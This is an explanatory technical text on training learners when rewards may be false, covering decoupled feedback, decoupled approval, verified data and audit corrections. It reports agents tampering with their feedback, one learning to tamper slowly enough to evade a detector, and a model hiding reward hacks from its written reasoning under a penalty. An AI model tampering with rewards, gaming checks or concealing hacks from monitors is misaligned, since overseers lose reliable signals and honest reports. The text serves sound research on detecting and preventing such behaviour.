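Decoupled feedback, which gives the learner information about a state while it is in a different state, can reveal which rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with such feedback, a limited number of corrupt states can no longer mislead the learner. Keeping a policy close to its starting point limits the damage from false rewards but does not identify them.

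### Reports from other states

At each step, the learner receives a report about a randomly chosen state, not necessarily the one it is in. A state is corrupt if reports the learner receives there may be false, whichever state they describe. This definition fits a faulty sensor. Water that short-circuits the house robot's sensor in the shower can garble every report the robot receives there, but not reports about the shower that it receives in the kitchen.

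Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. Suppose the learner is told in both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. Both values must be right, because either could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes only the reward of the state it is in, so it sees 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Either observation could be false, so the two states could also both be worth 0 or both be worth 1.

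Two reports settle the question only if they agree. If they disagree, the learner cannot tell which is false, and it needs a third to break the tie. The general theorem assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that the learner can get from any state to any other. It can then learn every true reward in finite expected time if, for each state, it can receive reports about that state either

- in at least one state known to be safe, or
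- in more than 2q different states.

The proof uses a majority vote. Any report that arrives in a safe state is true. If none arrives in a safe state, at most q of the reports are false, so more than q are true. The true reports all agree, so they form the majority.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails this condition because the learner gets reports about each state only from that state itself. One reporting state is more than 2q only if q is zero, so a single possible corruption breaks the guarantee for every state not known to be safe.

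In the earlier example with ten states, two corrupt states could cause a regret of 0.9 per step. If the learner can receive reports about all ten states in each state, at least eight of the ten reports about any state are true. A learner that moves at random needs about 520 steps on average to collect all 100 reports, and can then stay in the best state. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent's average regret per step tends to zero under the theorem's conditions.

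This theorem covers corruption that depends on where a report arrives. It does not cover a mistake about the thing being judged, such as a supervisor's consistent misjudgement of one state, because that mistake is the same wherever the report arrives. For example, rerunning a test suite from a protected copy on another machine will expose a program that passes by rewriting the tests, but not one that passes because the tests have a gap.

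### Judging an action that the learner does not take

Sometimes all feedback must pass through something the learner can change. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this case. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The learner carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. The policy update uses the rating of the query, not the result of the action taken.

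The rating is meant to cover an action's long-term consequences, so the learner only has to seek the highest rating at each step. It therefore also gains nothing by preparing to tamper later.

Let δ(s, k) be the honest rating of query k in state s. Suppose the action taken leads to a situation that adds an amount c to whatever rating arrives. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

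The last term splits into two factors because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query. The action probabilities must sum to 1, so any increase in some is offset by a decrease in others. The second factor is therefore zero, which leaves only the honest ratings.

For example, suppose a policy works half the time and presses a button the other half. The supervisor rates work at 1 and pressing the button at 0, but pressing it adds 10 to the rating that arrives in that step. If the learner asks about the action it takes, work earns 1 and the button earns 10, so training favours the button. With decoupled approval, half of all ratings are 10 too high, whichever action they concern. Work then averages 6 and the button 5, which preserves the difference of 1 in the supervisor's original ratings. The ratings are noisier, however, because only some of them include the extra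 10 points.

A similar calculation applies to pass-or-fail rewards, though Uesato and colleagues' proof does not cover them. Suppose the policy tampers with probability τ, and tampering makes an otherwise perfect test accept everything until the next task. A correct query always passes and a wrong one passes with probability τ, so the Youden index is J = 1 − τ. Decoupling turns an exploitable error into random noise, and updates still favour correct responses on average. But if the altered test stays in place, every later query passes and the learner gets no more information.

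Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback reaches the agent through pairs of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number, and the agent can push the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the number is ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
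| Q-learning from approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling then cut tampering by a further half to two thirds. The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks. Each figure averages only two training runs.

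The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were accurate from the start. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees. The agents also needed roughly 100 million steps. The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings only of queries about themselves. One example would be an assistant persuading its user that flattery is helpful.

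### Choosing with verified data

Decoupling changes how a learner gets each piece of feedback. Another approach adds a small set of verified data and leaves the rest untrusted. When most of a sample is false, the method of Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant produces a short list of answers, and a small verified set can be enough to choose among them.

Suppose the list contains five rules, one of them correct and each of the others wrong on at least 10% of inputs. Each verified example has at least a 10% chance of exposing any given wrong rule, so after 42 examples the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 5%. A list of 100 rules would need only 73 examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

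This works only if the list is short, unlike the million or so correctness rules that fit the 20 accepted programs. The verified examples must also come from the distribution that matters, because examples collected from the starting policy may not include an error that the policy learns to make later.

### Correcting the update with audits

Audits during training avoid the second problem because they check the responses that the current policy writes. Moya and colleagues use them to achieve the selective control that they prove impossible with the verifier alone. As before, p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H that of an accepted error, and the verifier accepts every correct response. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance probability p_G + p_H, and let h be the gradient of p_H, estimated from audits. Ordinary training moves the parameters along g. Projected audit correction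 moves them along

g − λ × (h − (h·g / ‖g‖²) g),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in brackets is the part of h at right angles to g. Moving against it does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

For example, a model with two parameters might have g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary training then raises accepted errors at a rate of 0.6 and correct responses at 0.4. The part of h at right angles to g is (0, 0.8), so with λ = 1 the corrected update is (1, −0.8). This update lowers accepted errors at a rate of 0.04 and raises correct responses at 1.04. Subtracting all of h would give (0.4, −0.8), which lowers accepted errors faster, at 0.4, but raises correct responses more slowly, at 0.8.

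Write h⊥ for the part of h at right angles to g. The theorem states that accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common whenever

λ‖h⊥‖² > h·g,

which in the example requires λ above about 0.94. It also limits q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, over a whole training run. Let D be an upper limit on how fast the verifier's reward pushes up the log-odds of an accepted error against a correct response. Let κ be a constant such that ‖h⊥‖² is always at least κ times p_H. Then

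q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The effect of the starting share fades, and the remaining limit is D/(4λκ). If D = 0.2 and λκ = 1, that is 5%.

The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy may produce during training. A developer could rarely guarantee this with a fixed list of audited responses. In Moya and colleagues' bandit simulations, a list that covered only a small part of the errors left the probability of accepted errors high. Random audits are more practical. If each accepted response has a 25% chance of being audited, counting each error found four times gives the right gradient on average. However, individual estimates are noisier, and every accepted response must be eligible for audit.

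Moya and colleagues also tried the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model went through 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each. These are averages over five runs, measured on new prompts:

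| Training | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | None |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | None |
| Projected correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |
| Subtracting all of h, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | Not comparable |

The projection raised accuracy early on but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. The quarter-audit result is more useful, because a developer who can audit every accepted response could use the audits as the reward. The task had one obvious shortcut, so a few audits were enough to reveal what most of the errors had in common. A suite with many unrelated gaps would probably need more audits.

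### How many audits to run

If a share s of responses is wrong, n random audits find at least one wrong response with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. To reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

| Share that is wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

In the running example, 2% of all programs are wrong but accepted, and these make up 5% of accepted programs. A developer who audits only accepted programs therefore needs 59 audits to find one such case, instead of 149 when auditing all programs. Estimating the 5% share to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 audits.

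These numbers apply to only one policy, and the share can change with each update. A developer who wants the same assurance at 20 points in training therefore needs 20 sets of audits, or 1,180 checks at a 5% share. The developer must also choose the responses to audit at random, after the policy has written them. Otherwise the policy could learn to behave well only where it can predict an audit.

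The formula assumes that an audit never misses an error. If the auditor recognises only half of the wrong programs, the number of audits needed rises from 59 to 119. If the auditor always misses one kind of error, no number of audits will find it.

### When training reaches the second channel

A second source of information can be reliable at first and lose its value once the learner trains against it. Uesato and colleagues saw this when they gave their apple-collecting agent a penalty from a tampering detector. The detector had caught every previously unseen tampering episode from an ordinary agent. An agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Overall, it tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector.

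A language model's written reasoning is another such source, since it often contains mentions of the shortcuts the model takes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

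If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have detected a slight decline, from 89 to 80. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It was a small run, separate from any production model.

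Audit correction carries the same risk because it feeds the audits back into training. If the auditor and the verifier both accept some wrong response, the correction does not discourage it. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping one check out of training. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector only to decide whether to deploy a system. Even then, repeatedly retraining until a model passes would select for models that evade the detector.

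### Drawing the right conclusion from a clean record

Everitt and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the learner uses clean information correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests this with language models in a two-option game where one option gives a point and the other gives nothing. A reporter gives accurate results for four rounds. After that, the options may swap rewards, the reporter may start to reverse every result, or both may happen. A swap alone and a reversal alone produce identical reports.

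The prompt then gives a verified record of what one later round really paid, next to the report for that round. A reporter that starts reversing results never stops, so this one comparison settles the question. Three models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning:

| | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a false reporter | 93–94% | 100% | 99.6% |
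| Called an accurate reporter false when nothing had changed | 16% | 38% | 26% |
| Called an accurate reporter false when the payouts had swapped | 24% | 58% | 48% |

The mistakes depended on irrelevant details. The Qwen models did worse when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama did worse when a different letter stood for "accurate". Reading difficulties explain part of the results in the last row, since Llama was right only 74% of the time in that situation even when the prompt stated the answer, but they do not explain the 38% for Qwen2.5 72B, which made no mistakes in the corresponding test.

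If 5% of reporters were false and a model wrongly accused 38% of the accurate ones, only about 12% of its accusations would be right. An agent that reversed the rewards after each accusation would mostly corrupt good data. But the models tested did not consistently act on their own verdicts. After correctly identifying a reporter as false, the Qwen models still followed its reports about a new pair of options more than 80% of the time.

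All three models date from 2024, and a model that can reason before answering might do better. If the check only compares two numbers, a developer can also have a short program outside the model do it.
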